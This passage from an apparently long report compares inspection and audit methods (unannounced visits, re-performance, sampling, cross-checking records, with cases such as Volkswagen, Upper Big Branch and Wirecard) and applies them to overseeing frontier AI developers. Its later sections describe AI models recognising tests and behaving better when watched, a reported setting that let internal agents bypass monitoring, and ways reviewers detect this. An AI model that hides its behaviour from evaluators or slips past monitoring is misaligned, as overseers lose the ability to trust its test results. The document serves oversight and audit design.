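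The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found the same kind of problem with different data. For monitors that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the days they were off, whereas Zou had found almost no gap on that schedule. For daily monitors, it was about 4% higher when they were offline. A published calendar cannot explain the second figure, because daily monitors have no scheduled days off. The inspector general warned that local agencies could be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, but a wildfire could also both disable a monitor and pollute the air. The analysis did not identify malicious behaviour at any site. E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* describes one earlier case in Texas, where an unnamed organisation used state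 data to cut its emissions when a nearby monitor would detect them.

The EPA agreed to restrict the calendar to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. That should make cheating harder for factories, but not for the local governments in Zou's study, whose agencies still receive the calendar.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. It was the worst American coal-mining disaster in 40 years. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded that a badly maintained cutting machine had probably ignited methane, and that coal dust, which the company had let build up for months, spread the explosion through the mine. Federal law already prohibited advance notice of mine inspections, but the company's staff routinely gave it.

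Security guards at a Massey mine radioed the mine office when inspectors arrived at the gate, according to Power Magazine. Dispatchers then warned the crews underground, and later testified that managers had threatened them with consequences if they didn't. Before the inspectors reached the coal, crews fixed or hid hazards, and the company changed the ventilation in the areas the inspectors planned to visit. Jeffrey Harris, a miner, told the U.S. Senate in 2010 that Massey mines followed safety law only when inspectors were present.

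The company also kept two sets of books. The law required an examination book that listed every hazard and was open to inspectors and miners. A second set, for internal use, covered production and maintenance and included hazards missing from the first. In one production report, the company recorded shutting down a mining machine because of ventilation problems and a potentially explosive build-up of methane. Bobbie Pauley, a miner whose fiancé died in the explosion, told the Associated Press (2011) that the inspection report for the same shift showed no problem with gas, and that "you put in an inspection report what you wanted the inspectors to see."

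An MSHA official quoted in the magazine Safety+Health said that keeping a second book was legal but leaving hazards out of the official one was not. Inspectors relied on the official book to decide where to look, so the omissions could steer them away from some hazards. The radio warnings gave crews time to clean up the areas inspectors did visit.

Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's head of security, told investigators that company policy forbade warnings of inspections. In fact, he had ordered the guards to give them. A federal jury convicted him in October 2011 of making false statements. In 2015 another jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

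After the disaster, MSHA stepped up surprise visits in which inspectors sometimes arrived outside normal hours and took control of the mine's phones before anyone could call underground. The Labor Department still called advance notice "a serious problem" in a March 2012 news release, which appears in a U.S. House hearing record.

### Delay at the gate

Employers can also gain time by refusing to let the inspector in. When this happens, a workplace-safety inspector must end the inspection or limit it to the areas the employer has opened, according to Dunlap's *Inspections, Citations, and Proposed Penalties*. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an employer can insist on a warrant. A judge will usually grant one, but by then the employer has had time to prepare.

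The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to tell foreign drug factories about inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, although it normally inspected domestic ones without notice, according to 2019 testimony by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Inspectors abroad also often relied on translators supplied by the factory.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would conduct more unannounced inspections abroad, building on trials in India and China. It said it conducts about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, covering food and medical products. It also said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections, even though the foreign companies often had weeks to prepare.

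That comparison does not measure the effect of notice, because the foreign sites may be worse or the FDA may choose riskier ones to visit. But if foreign factories clean up for inspectors as the kitchens in Arizona did, the real difference is larger than in the FDA's figures. The FDA also has a stronger remedy for delay than the workplace-safety agency does. Since 2012 it has been able to treat drugs as adulterated, and keep them out of the country, if the factory that made them delays or refuses an inspection.

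### What a week's notice would hide at an AI developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that surprise would matter less at an AI developer for evidence that is hard to stage. As with hand-washing and plumbing in Las Vegas, a developer could change some of the evidence in an afternoon, while other evidence would have taken months to accumulate.

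| Evidence | What a developer could do with a week's notice | What surprise would add |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures and sign-off forms | Write the missing ones and tidy the rest | A view of the files as staff normally keep them |
| Staff interviews | Brief people on what to say, or send the most careful ones | Answers from whoever is on duty |
| Alert thresholds, AI agents' permissions and other settings | Tighten them, then loosen them after the visit | The settings in everyday use |
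| Alerts waiting for human review | Clear the backlog | The normal length of the queue |
| Several months of logs | Very little, short of deleting or forging entries | Little |
| Past decisions to release models | Write a better justification, but not change what the company released or when | Little |

Unannounced inspections would probably help most with checking settings. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that changing one setting could relabel the activity of Anthropic's internal AI agents so that it bypassed monitoring. METR reported this as a flaw, not an attempt to deceive. But a developer that wanted to deceive a reviewer could make an equally small change before an announced visit and reverse it afterwards.

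Software companies keep better records of their own past than restaurants do. If a developer's systems log every change to its settings, a reviewer who gave a month's notice could still see that someone tightened an alert threshold three days before the visit. A complete history of changes would therefore provide much of the benefit of a surprise inspection at lower cost. But the developer also controls the history and could leave changes out of it, as Massey left hazards out of its official book.

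Spot checks are more useful for practices that leave poor records. For example, a reviewer could ask the engineer on duty at ten at night what happens when a serious alert comes in, or see whether staff share passwords to systems that hold model weights. A developer that knew the date could defeat these checks by coaching the engineer or having staff stop sharing passwords that week.

Even when a company doesn't know an inspection is coming, its models may detect that they are being tested. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. A test that a model recognises is in effect an announced inspection. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading logs of the model's ordinary work as well as running new tests.

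### An agreed window with a random date

Developers have practical reasons to resist spot checks. Charnock and colleagues expect that a developer may need time to vet the reviewers, prepare company-managed devices and arrange supervision, interviews and access to its systems. It might also have to free up staff at short notice, or pause or modify a large training run. In the spot checks they describe, the developer would know the agreed period in which a visit could occur, but not the day.

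Such a window nearly solves the problem of vetting, because the developer can approve the reviewers before it opens. Nuclear inspection already works this way. Countries must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, but the agency can still visit unannounced. An AI developer should approve more people than any one visit needs, so that a reviewer's travel plans don't give away the date.

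Devices are nearly as easy, since the developer can keep prepared laptops at the office. But somebody has to switch on the reviewers' accounts that morning, and the notification could warn staff of the visit, as the guards' radio did at Upper Big Branch. Leaving the accounts active throughout the window would avoid this, though the developer's security team would have to watch them for misuse. Staff time is a weaker objection, because one purpose of an unannounced visit is to talk to whoever happens to be at work.

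Even with the window, reviewers may well draw a date that falls during a training run, since runs can last for weeks. They can still read logs, copy settings and interview staff without stopping the run. Charnock and colleagues also note that reviewers can test saved copies of a model while its training continues. Live attacks on a developer's monitoring systems are more disruptive because they can set off false alarms, so reviewers could schedule those separately. Reviewers should not let the developer rule out dates because of a training run. Many of its promises matter most during the largest runs, and a developer that wanted to put off an inspection could always cite a run as the reason.

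A badly designed window also makes visits predictable. Suppose the developer knows there will be exactly one visit in 90 days. On the first day, the chance of a visit is 1 in 90. If nobody has come before day 81, the chance that day is 1 in 10, and by the last day a visit is certain. If the reviewers come in the first week, the developer can relax for the rest of the window, nearly three months.

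A daily draw with a 1-in-90 chance of a visit would keep the risk constant. The average would still be one visit per 90 days, but about 37% of 90-day periods would have no visit and 26% would have two or more. Developers and reviewers would find that harder to budget for. They could agree on a yearly maximum, as long as it was high enough that the developer would rarely reach it and know that no more visits would come that year.

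Once inside, the reviewers should first copy the current settings and permissions, because an engineer can change a setting in seconds. Restaurants in Las Vegas improved their inspection results with 84 minutes' warning. The agreement should also set a short limit on how long the developer may keep reviewers waiting at reception. Under a voluntary arrangement, reviewers who were turned away would have no power comparable to the FDA's power to block a factory's drugs, but they could at least publish the date and length of every delay.

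## Repeating the control or the test

An unannounced visit lets an inspector see how a site normally runs, but she still has to find out whether its controls work. She can ask people about the controls, watch people carry them out, read the records, or repeat a control herself and compare her result with the company's. Auditors call this last method re-performance, and it is the hardest check to pass with paperwork.

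### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of American public companies. Its standard for auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*, lists four kinds of test. In order from least to most evidence ordinarily produced, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. An auditor could apply these tests to the earlier rule that two managers must approve any payment above $10,000.

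To test the control by inquiry, an auditor asks the two managers how they approve payments, and they describe the rule correctly. Managers who know the rule but sign everything unread would give the same answer. A manager may also be sincere but wrong, for instance if a clerk has been using her password. Under the PCAOB's general audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Interviewing forty managers instead of two would add little, because more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its poor quality.

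Inquiry still helps auditors find out where to look. They often do a "walkthrough", in which they follow one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking questions along the way. Asking what happens when a manager is on holiday may reveal a gap that nobody wrote down.

An auditor using observation sits with the managers one Tuesday while they approve that day's payments. This shows that the managers know how to do it, but the PCAOB warns that the evidence covers only that moment and that people may work differently when watched, as the restaurant staff in Las Vegas did.

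Inspecting documents lets the auditor look at the rest of the year. She pulls the records of 60 payments and checks that each has two approvals dated before the money left. Nobody can improve last March's approvals for her visit without forging records. However, a signature shows only that a manager signed, not that he read the invoice. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American group for the auditing profession, warns that a sign-off is by itself little or no evidence that a review was effective.

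In re-performance, the auditor collects the invoice, the order and the delivery note for each payment and decides for herself whether to approve it. If both managers approved an invoice for goods that never arrived, she has found paper compliance, even though both signatures are genuine. She can also enter an invented $12,000 payment with only one approval into a test copy of the payment software to see whether the software blocks it.

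Re-performance takes more work than the other tests, so it makes sense to save it for the controls whose failure would matter most. It also can't make up for a badly designed control. If a clerk has split a large payment to stay under the approval limit, an auditor who repeats every required approval will find nothing wrong.

### How many cases to check

An auditor can rarely repeat every case, but a small random sample can be enough to find a failure. If a control fails in a share *d* of cases, the chance that one random case passes is 1 − *d*, and the chance that *n* random cases all pass is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

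| Control fails in | 25 cases | 60 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% of cases | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of cases | 22% | 45% | 95% |

Sixty clean cases are thus good evidence that a control fails less than about 5% of the time, but poor evidence that it never fails, which matters if a single failure could be a disaster. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a failure when she sees one. If the managers sign bad invoices without reading them, she could inspect the signatures on 300 payments and still find nothing wrong.

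The sample also has to come from a complete list. Suppose a company made 2,000 large payments last year and 100 of them, or 5%, lacked proper approval. The accounts department gives the auditor a list exported from the approval software. If 80 of the 100 bad payments never went through that software, the list has 1,920 payments and only 20 bad ones. Her chance of catching a bad payment in a sample of 60 drops from 95% to 47%. If all 100 bypassed the software, her chance is zero however many payments she checks.

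The PCAOB therefore requires auditors who rely on a company's information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. Here the auditor could start from the bank statement, which includes payments whether or not anyone approved them. She also has to draw the cases herself, because the formula doesn't apply if the company picks them. If she picks the most suspicious cases, which is often sensible, she cannot project the results to the rest.

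### A date or a period

The two types of SOC 2 security report, which companies often show their customers, also differ in coverage. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls a company uses to protect the data it handles. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022).

A company may have a rule that it cancels the accounts of employees who leave. For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether this control is suitably designed on a particular date, such as 1 March. For a Type 2 report, she also tests whether it operated over a period. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one such test, in which the auditor samples the employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access. A company with a well-designed rule could get a clean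 Type 1 report even if it never cancelled an account.

A Type 2 report also has to describe the auditor's tests and their results, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A customer should read this part first, because it shows whether the auditor re-performed anything or mostly asked questions. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors who promise results within weeks or even hours, and warns that a rushed examiner may take the client's word on matters that need more thorough work.

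In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

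Reviewers who check accounting firms' work now have guidance on detecting copied work, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). They compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Different companies have different risks, so identical testing suggests that nobody considered each company's risks.

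### Volkswagen

Re-performance can also fail when an honest, skilled auditor does every step correctly. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test, and passed again when a laboratory repeated it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, and the cars sold in the United States seemed a good example. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them, according to the university team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

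For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them over five routes in California: a highway, the centres of three cities, and a hilly road up towards Mount Baldy. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, ran the two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, was 0.044 grams per kilometre.

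| Car | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No data | At or below the limit, except on the hilly route (about 10 times) |

The laboratory repeated the test twice on the Jetta and three times on the Passat, and the results varied little. More repeats would have made the results more precise, but they would still have been misleading.

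The team had good reasons to trust the road figures. They had found no fault codes in the cars and had compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments using the Passat. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions, because diesel cars usually emit more after a cold start. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic.

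None of this proved cheating. Climbing hills strains any engine, as the BMW's figure shows, and the Passat met the limit when cruising on flat highway. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. They published in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers did not admit to the regulator until 3 September 2015 that the cars had a "defeat device", in this case software that recognised the official test and controlled emissions properly only during it.

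An emissions test on rollers is easy to detect because the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the car's speed follows a published schedule. Defeat devices aren't new. The EPA sued Volkswagen over them on four of its 1973 models, and the company settled for $120,000, according to a history that Carder and colleagues cite. Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators measure emissions on the road and use "surprise" driving cycles that change from time to time. The PCAOB applies a milder version of this idea to audits, telling auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

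### Repeating an AI developer's tests

A reviewer at a frontier AI developer could use re-performance in three ways. The reviewer could also make a comparison with ordinary use, as the road test did in the Volkswagen case. The computing needs in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Access | Computing | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run a sample of safety tests | The model version the developer tested, its prompts, tools and scoring rules, and a list of every run | About as much as the original runs in the sample | Tests that are too easy or too narrow |
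| Match the tested model to the deployed one | Supervised access to the stored model and the servers that run it | Very little | Changes to the filters and instructions around the model |
| Feed known cases through a safeguard | An account the developer won't ban, or permission to plant cases in internal systems | Little, for a few thousand cases | Attacks unlike any of the cases |
| Compare test behaviour with ordinary use | Logs of real work, with private details removed | Moderate, if AI does most of the reading | Rare behaviour, and harm that no reader recognises |

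The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests but more often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Repeating tests can expose programming errors, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording.

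Those are the right tests to check first, but they are hand-picked, so they provide little information about the rest. A reviewer should also re-run a random sample. If a developer has run several hundred tests and misreported 5% of the results, re-running 60 at random would give at least a 95% chance of including a misreported one. The list from which the sample is drawn must contain every run, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a developer could run a test five times, report the most reassuring score, and leave the other four runs off the list.

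A reviewer also has to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks in the developer's run. If its true success rate is 12% and each attempt is independent, two runs of the same test will usually differ by no more than about nine tasks. A score of 15 in the second run would therefore be consistent with chance, but a score of 30 would need another explanation. The reviewer and the developer should agree on the tolerance before the re-run, when neither knows which of them it will favour.

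Repeating a test exactly also repeats its faults. Some of Anthropic's evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and an exact repeat would have omitted them too. The Frontier Model Forum therefore distinguishes confirming a developer's results from testing the same claim with the assessor's own methods. An overseer needs to do both, just as investigators needed both laboratory and road tests in the Volkswagen case.

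### Matching the model and testing the safeguard

A correct test result gives little assurance if customers are using a different model. To check, the reviewer can compute a cryptographic hash of the tested model's weights file and another of the weights file on the servers that customers use. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file changes. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same.

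A mismatch between the hashes of the tested and deployed models is harder to interpret than a match, because developers may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. The reviewer would then have to re-run some of the tests on the compressed version. Even if the hashes match, the instructions, filters and tools around the model may differ from those in the test, and any of these differences could make the product more dangerous than the tested version.

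Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to AI systems can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose automated monitoring of the parts that change fast, with a new review after major events such as a release. For example, a developer could have a small program report the hash of each model it puts into service, but an auditor would still have to make sure that the program was reading the real servers. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper judges that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

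Safeguards are easier to test than whole models, because a reviewer can prepare cases with known right answers. To test a filter that should block help with biological weapons, she might send it 300 requests it should refuse and 1,000 harmless biology questions. She needs the harmless ones because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the filter stops all 300 dangerous requests, she can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. Real attackers will try other kinds of requests, so she should also have skilled people try to get past the filter using any method they choose.

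She should keep the cases secret and write new ones each time. A developer that has seen them can adjust its filter to block those 300 requests and little else.

Inside the company, the reviewer should test the people as well as the software. Suppose the developer promises that AI will search the logs of its internal agents for trouble and staff will follow up on alerts. With permission from a few senior managers, she could plant a fake record of an agent copying files it shouldn't touch, then time how long staff take to investigate. If the software raises an alert within seconds but nobody opens it for a month, the developer is complying only on paper.

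### Models that recognise tests

AI models can detect the artificial features of a test, much as Volkswagen's software did. During training, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 came to mention possible tests more often. The model may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. But the mentions don't show that o3 behaved any better when it suspected a test.

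If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the sampling formula greatly overstates the chance of catching a violation. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of its ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and follows the rule in all of those. It will break the rule in only 0.5% of tests. Sixty tests then have a 26% chance of catching a violation, instead of the 95% the formula gives, and the reviewer would need about 600 tests to reach 95%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will be enough.

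Volkswagen's engineers knew about the defeat device and eventually confessed. A model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. The developer would then be as badly misled as the reviewer, who could not uncover the problem through interviews and internal emails, as they might with a deliberate scheme.

Reviewers have an advantage over the team in California because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time. They might replace an obviously invented company name with a realistic one, or put the task inside a large collection of real files. If the model breaks the rules much more often once these signs of a test are gone, the earlier clean result was weak evidence of compliance. If its behavior doesn't change, that is some reassurance, though the model may be responding to a clue that nobody thought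 to remove.

The closest equivalent to driving the cars on the road is reading logs of the model's ordinary work and counting how often it breaks the same rules there. As with the BMW on the hill, a higher rate than in the tests could have an innocent cause, such as harder tasks. The reviewer can check this by turning a sample of the logged tasks into tests and running the model on them. If the model broke the rules in the original work but follows them in the re-run, the difficulty of the tasks can't be the reason.

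## Checking disclosures against records made for other purposes

A developer keeps logs of its models' ordinary work because it needs them to run its business. Reviewers can use records like these to catch a false statement with much less work than repeating a test. A false claim in a report is harder to sustain when it has to agree with records that other people keep or that the business itself depends on.

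Suppose a factory reports that it treats its waste water on all 250 working days a year, which takes 50 kilograms of lime a day. Its invoices show that it bought 2,000 kilograms, enough for 40 days. The managers could forge invoices for the other 10,500 kilograms, but the supplier's books would not show the sales. They could buy the lime and throw it away, but then skipping the treatment would save them much less. They would also have to explain the low electricity bill for the pumps. Lime left over from the year before might account for part of the gap, so the inspector should ask about stocks before accusing anyone.

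She can look for records that match the factory's claims, which may show that treatment it reported never happened. She can also start from the records and look for things the factory left out, such as an injury that appears in a clinic's files but not in the factory's accident book.

### How far the company controls the record

| Record | What falsifying it would take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
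| Outsiders' records, such as bank balances, electricity bills and satellite readings | The outsider's help, or a forgery that a direct enquiry would expose | Often too coarse to show one site or one day |
| Purchases and payroll | False accounts that suppliers, employees or the tax office could contradict | Show what the company paid for, but not what it did with it |
| Machine logs | Access to the machine, its sensor or the stored log | A working machine will faithfully record a false input |
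| Staff's working reports | Staff who work from false information or keep a second set | Often patchy and informal |
| Reports written for the regulator | A willing author | The company knows exactly who will read them |

Massey's production reports included hazards missing from the book it kept for inspectors, because crews needed the information to run the mine. A record's reliability also depends on how it reaches the inspector. A bank statement that arrives through the company is little better than the company's own word, since the company could have altered it.

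### Wirecard

To confirm a bank balance, an auditor should write to the bank at an address she found herself and have the bank reply directly to her. EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for a decade. Between 2016 and 2018 it did not check directly with OCBC, a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly held the money.

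The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY has said Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. Even if that is right, an auditor who cannot question the bank could ask the client to move some of the money to a bank that will answer her. EY also had a warning in March 2016, when the trustee sent it a written statement that Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain. He then confirmed that he held the cash after all.

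In October 2019, after the Financial Times had questioned whether much of Wirecard's business existed, the company's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) describes nearly six months of late documents and postponed interviews. Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate. Wirecard had no databases of its own for the disputed business in 2016 and 2017, and the partner companies that processed the payments did not cooperate. KPMG also lacked bank confirmations for the trust accounts. It concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed.

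By June 2020, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing* (Thomson, 2020) reported that EY could not confirm the balances and that Wirecard disclosed evidence of "spurious balance confirmations". Both banks said they had no dealings with Wirecard, and one said that a document supposedly showing an account there carried forged signatures, according to the Macau Daily Times. Wirecard's *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) then admitted that the money probably did not exist. The banks' answers had settled whether the money existed, which KPMG could not determine from the company's documents.

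Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, says he was a victim of the fraud. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the judges at his trial called this claim baseless in September 2026. They plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### Power plants under a satellite

Some outside records come from instruments that the company cannot tamper with. In July 2014 China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions, and to 50 in "key" regions, which were more polluted and populous. Plants already had to publish hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys.

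Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared those readings with NASA satellite measurements. They had chimney data for 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, from every source, so for the comparison they used only the 35 plants that made up at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. They then estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, after adjusting both for the season and the satellite data for the weather.

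| Region | Change in plants' reported readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| New limit of 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| New limit of 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

These figures are on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls, so the reported 50.9% is an actual drop of about 40%. Satellite data showed that the air had improved in the regions with the looser limit, but showed no improvement in the regions with the stricter limit, where plants had reported a larger one.

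The satellite figure for the strict regions has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But if the satellite readings had tracked the plants' reports there as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 33%, well outside that margin. A bigger worry is that the strict regions supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which implies seven or eight plants.

Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. Monitors at nearby factories showed no significant change, so those factories probably hadn't cancelled out the plants' cuts by polluting more. Winter heating didn't explain the result either. They could not rule out that plants had shifted work to dirtier units without monitors, in which case every published reading could be true and still contribute to a false overall impression. Not every plant was cheating, though. In the strict regions,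 plants' own data showed them meeting the new limit only about half the time at first, and plants inventing data would be unlikely to report so many violations.

Plants that could not meet the limit also had a reason to falsify their readings, because China had historically punished false data less severely than excess pollution.

### What automatic monitors changed

China's cities once collected their own air-pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials' careers depended partly on the results. From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so the switch mainly removed cities' chance to choose or change the readings before anyone else saw them.

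*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35%, and the increase lasted. The 2020 working version covers 654 stations in 123 cities and puts the jump at 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

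Cities could switch before their deadline, and some might have picked a date when seasonal changes would hide the jump. But the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself had an even larger jump, of 57 micrograms. Cities also had less incentive to falsify nitrogen dioxide readings, because PM10 almost always determined the official pollution index and nitrogen dioxide rarely did. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results. They found a jump in the satellite data for one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

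Of the 74 cities with enough data to judge separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise. The jump is therefore strong evidence that many cities had under-reported pollution, but it is weak evidence that a particular city did so unless we also have that city's own figures.

Automation made it harder to edit the data, so some officials interfered with the air that reached the sensor. In Xi'an, a defendant kept the key to a monitoring station and memorised its password when the station moved in February 2016, according to a court summary published by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. He and a colleague then repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers, so the monitors accurately recorded air that had passed through cotton. Caixin Global's *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings* (2017) describes a second case in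 the city, in which a district environment chief told a subordinate to "use whatever measures possible" to lower the readings.

The central government moved the pollution-monitoring stations to private operators in 2016. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after a city gave other contracts to the firm running its monitors, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. So an independent record is worth keeping even after an overseer installs better monitoring equipment.

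### Statistical signs of invented data

An inspector without an outside record can still look for patterns that real measurements rarely produce, such as bunching just under a limit. From 2000, Chinese cities published a daily pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003, the requirements for a national award included at least 80% blue sky days. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) examined the index for 37 large cities. Natural variation should produce about as many days at 101 as at 100, but the paper found a sharp break at the threshold, which grew after 2003. Cities that won the award were especially unlikely to report a score just above 100 in the last quarter of the year if they were close to their target.

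Readings that bunch just under a limit can be honest, because a city that expects a score of 103 might tell factories to cut production that afternoon. Bunching shows that somebody cared about the limit, but an inspector needs a separate measurement, such as a satellite's, to tell whether pollution was cut or the readings were made up. Doctored data may still be useful, since Chen and colleagues found that the index rose and fell with visibility and satellite readings. Auditors' readings in the Indian state of Gujarat also bunched under the limit.

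Missing readings are suspicious when they coincide with bad conditions. Before automation, a Chinese city needed only 12 hours of PM10 readings to calculate a daily average. If PM10 was at 60 micrograms per cubic meter for half the day and 140 for the other half, a city that left out the dirty hours could report 60 instead of 100 without making up any readings. The automated system raised the minimum to 20 hours.

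Monitors do break, and may break most often when conditions are worst, so comparing the data before and after a gap is a better test than the gap itself. In the strict regions that Karplus and colleagues studied, plants reported gaps averaging 19 days, during which they said their pollution controls were not working properly. Their reported compliance was much better after the gap than before it, while in other regions it hardly changed. The improvement may reflect repaired equipment or manipulated data.

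Readings can also be too low, rather than missing, when conditions are bad. Turiel and Kaufmann's *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* compared official hourly readings from 2015 to 2017 with those from US diplomatic missions in five cities. It found evidence of under-reporting in four of the five, where official stations tended to read lower than the US ones when pollution was high.

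People who invent numbers also tend to choose some digits too often. When an instrument gives readings to several digits, the last digit should be close to random, so each digit should appear about 10% of the time. In 500 readings, about 50 should end in 5, and chance will rarely move that count by more than about 13. If 85 readings end in 5, chance is a very poor explanation, but a technician rounding to the nearest half-unit could easily explain the excess. First digits follow a different rule. In data that range from tens to millions, such as invoices, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. That rule doesn't hold for data in a narrow range, such as body temperatures, so a departure from it there isn't evidence that someone invented the numbers.

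Invented data are also often too smooth. After automation, the variability of monthly PM10 readings rose by around 42%, as Greenstone and colleagues expected if officials had been understating the highest readings. All these signs are easy to look for and can help an overseer decide which sites to visit. However, they don't show who changed a number, and a forger who knows the tests can generate convincing noise by computer.

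### Matching an AI developer's promises to its records

Most of a frontier AI developer's promises should leave traces in systems that its staff use for other reasons.

| Claim | Record to compare | Mismatch worth pursuing | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tested the model before release | Test-system timestamps and the first customer request in the billing records | Customers used the model before the tests finished | A small trial that the framework allows |
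| Its list of models is complete | Compute accounting | A large block of computing that no listed model explains | Failed training runs |
| It monitors all internal AI agents | Traffic logs from the servers that run the models | More requests on the servers than in the monitoring system | Retries and automatic health checks |
| It reported every serious incident | Internal tickets, in which staff log problems to fix | A serious ticket with no matching report | A false alarm or a duplicate |
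| It has 40 people working on safety | Payroll and team records | Payroll lists 25 | Contractors, or staff shared between teams |

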